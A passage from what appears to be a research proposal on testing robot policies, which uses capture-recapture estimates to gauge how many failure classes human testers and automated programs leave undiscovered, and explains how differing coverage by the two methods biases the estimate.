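Suppose that people find 20 failure classes and programs find 15, with six classes in common. Together they have found $20 + 15 - 6 = 29$. The programs found six of the people's 20 classes, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all the classes that exist, their 15 would imply a total of

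$$N = \frac{20 \times 15}{6} = 50.$$

On this estimate, 21 classes remain undiscovered. The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. With five shared classes, the total would be 60, and with seven it would be 43. The estimate also depends on whether the reviewers treat two similar failures as one class or two.

The larger problem is that the estimate assumes that a class found by people is no more or less likely than any other to be found by programs. That would be false if the methods favour different classes. Suppose the 29 known classes divide as follows:

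| Failure classes | Found by people | Found by programs | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic, affordance and recovery | 16 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Geometric and force | 4 | 12 | 3 | 16 |
| All classes together | 20 | 15 | 6 | 50 |

Estimating the two groups separately gives a total of 32 classes, which leaves only three undiscovered instead of 21. People and programs overlap little because they concentrate on different groups, but in the combined calculation a small overlap raises the estimate of undiscovered classes. That estimate would therefore be too high if the common claim were true.

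The estimate could also be too low. If both methods easily find the same obvious failures and tend to miss the same subtle ones, the overlap will be large and the policy will seem better understood than it is. The estimate will leave out any failure that requires a change outside the permitted list, such as a wet table.

A small overlap between the failures found by people and by programs is also hard to interpret without knowing how much two people's findings overlap. Afzal and colleagues cite a software experiment by Houdek and colleagues in which only 44% of the faults were found by more than one technique, but individual testers can differ widely too. The proposed study would have six people and six program runs in each setting, so researchers could compare every pair. If two people share no more failure classes than a person and a program do, the small overlap would not be evidence that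 human and automated testing differ.
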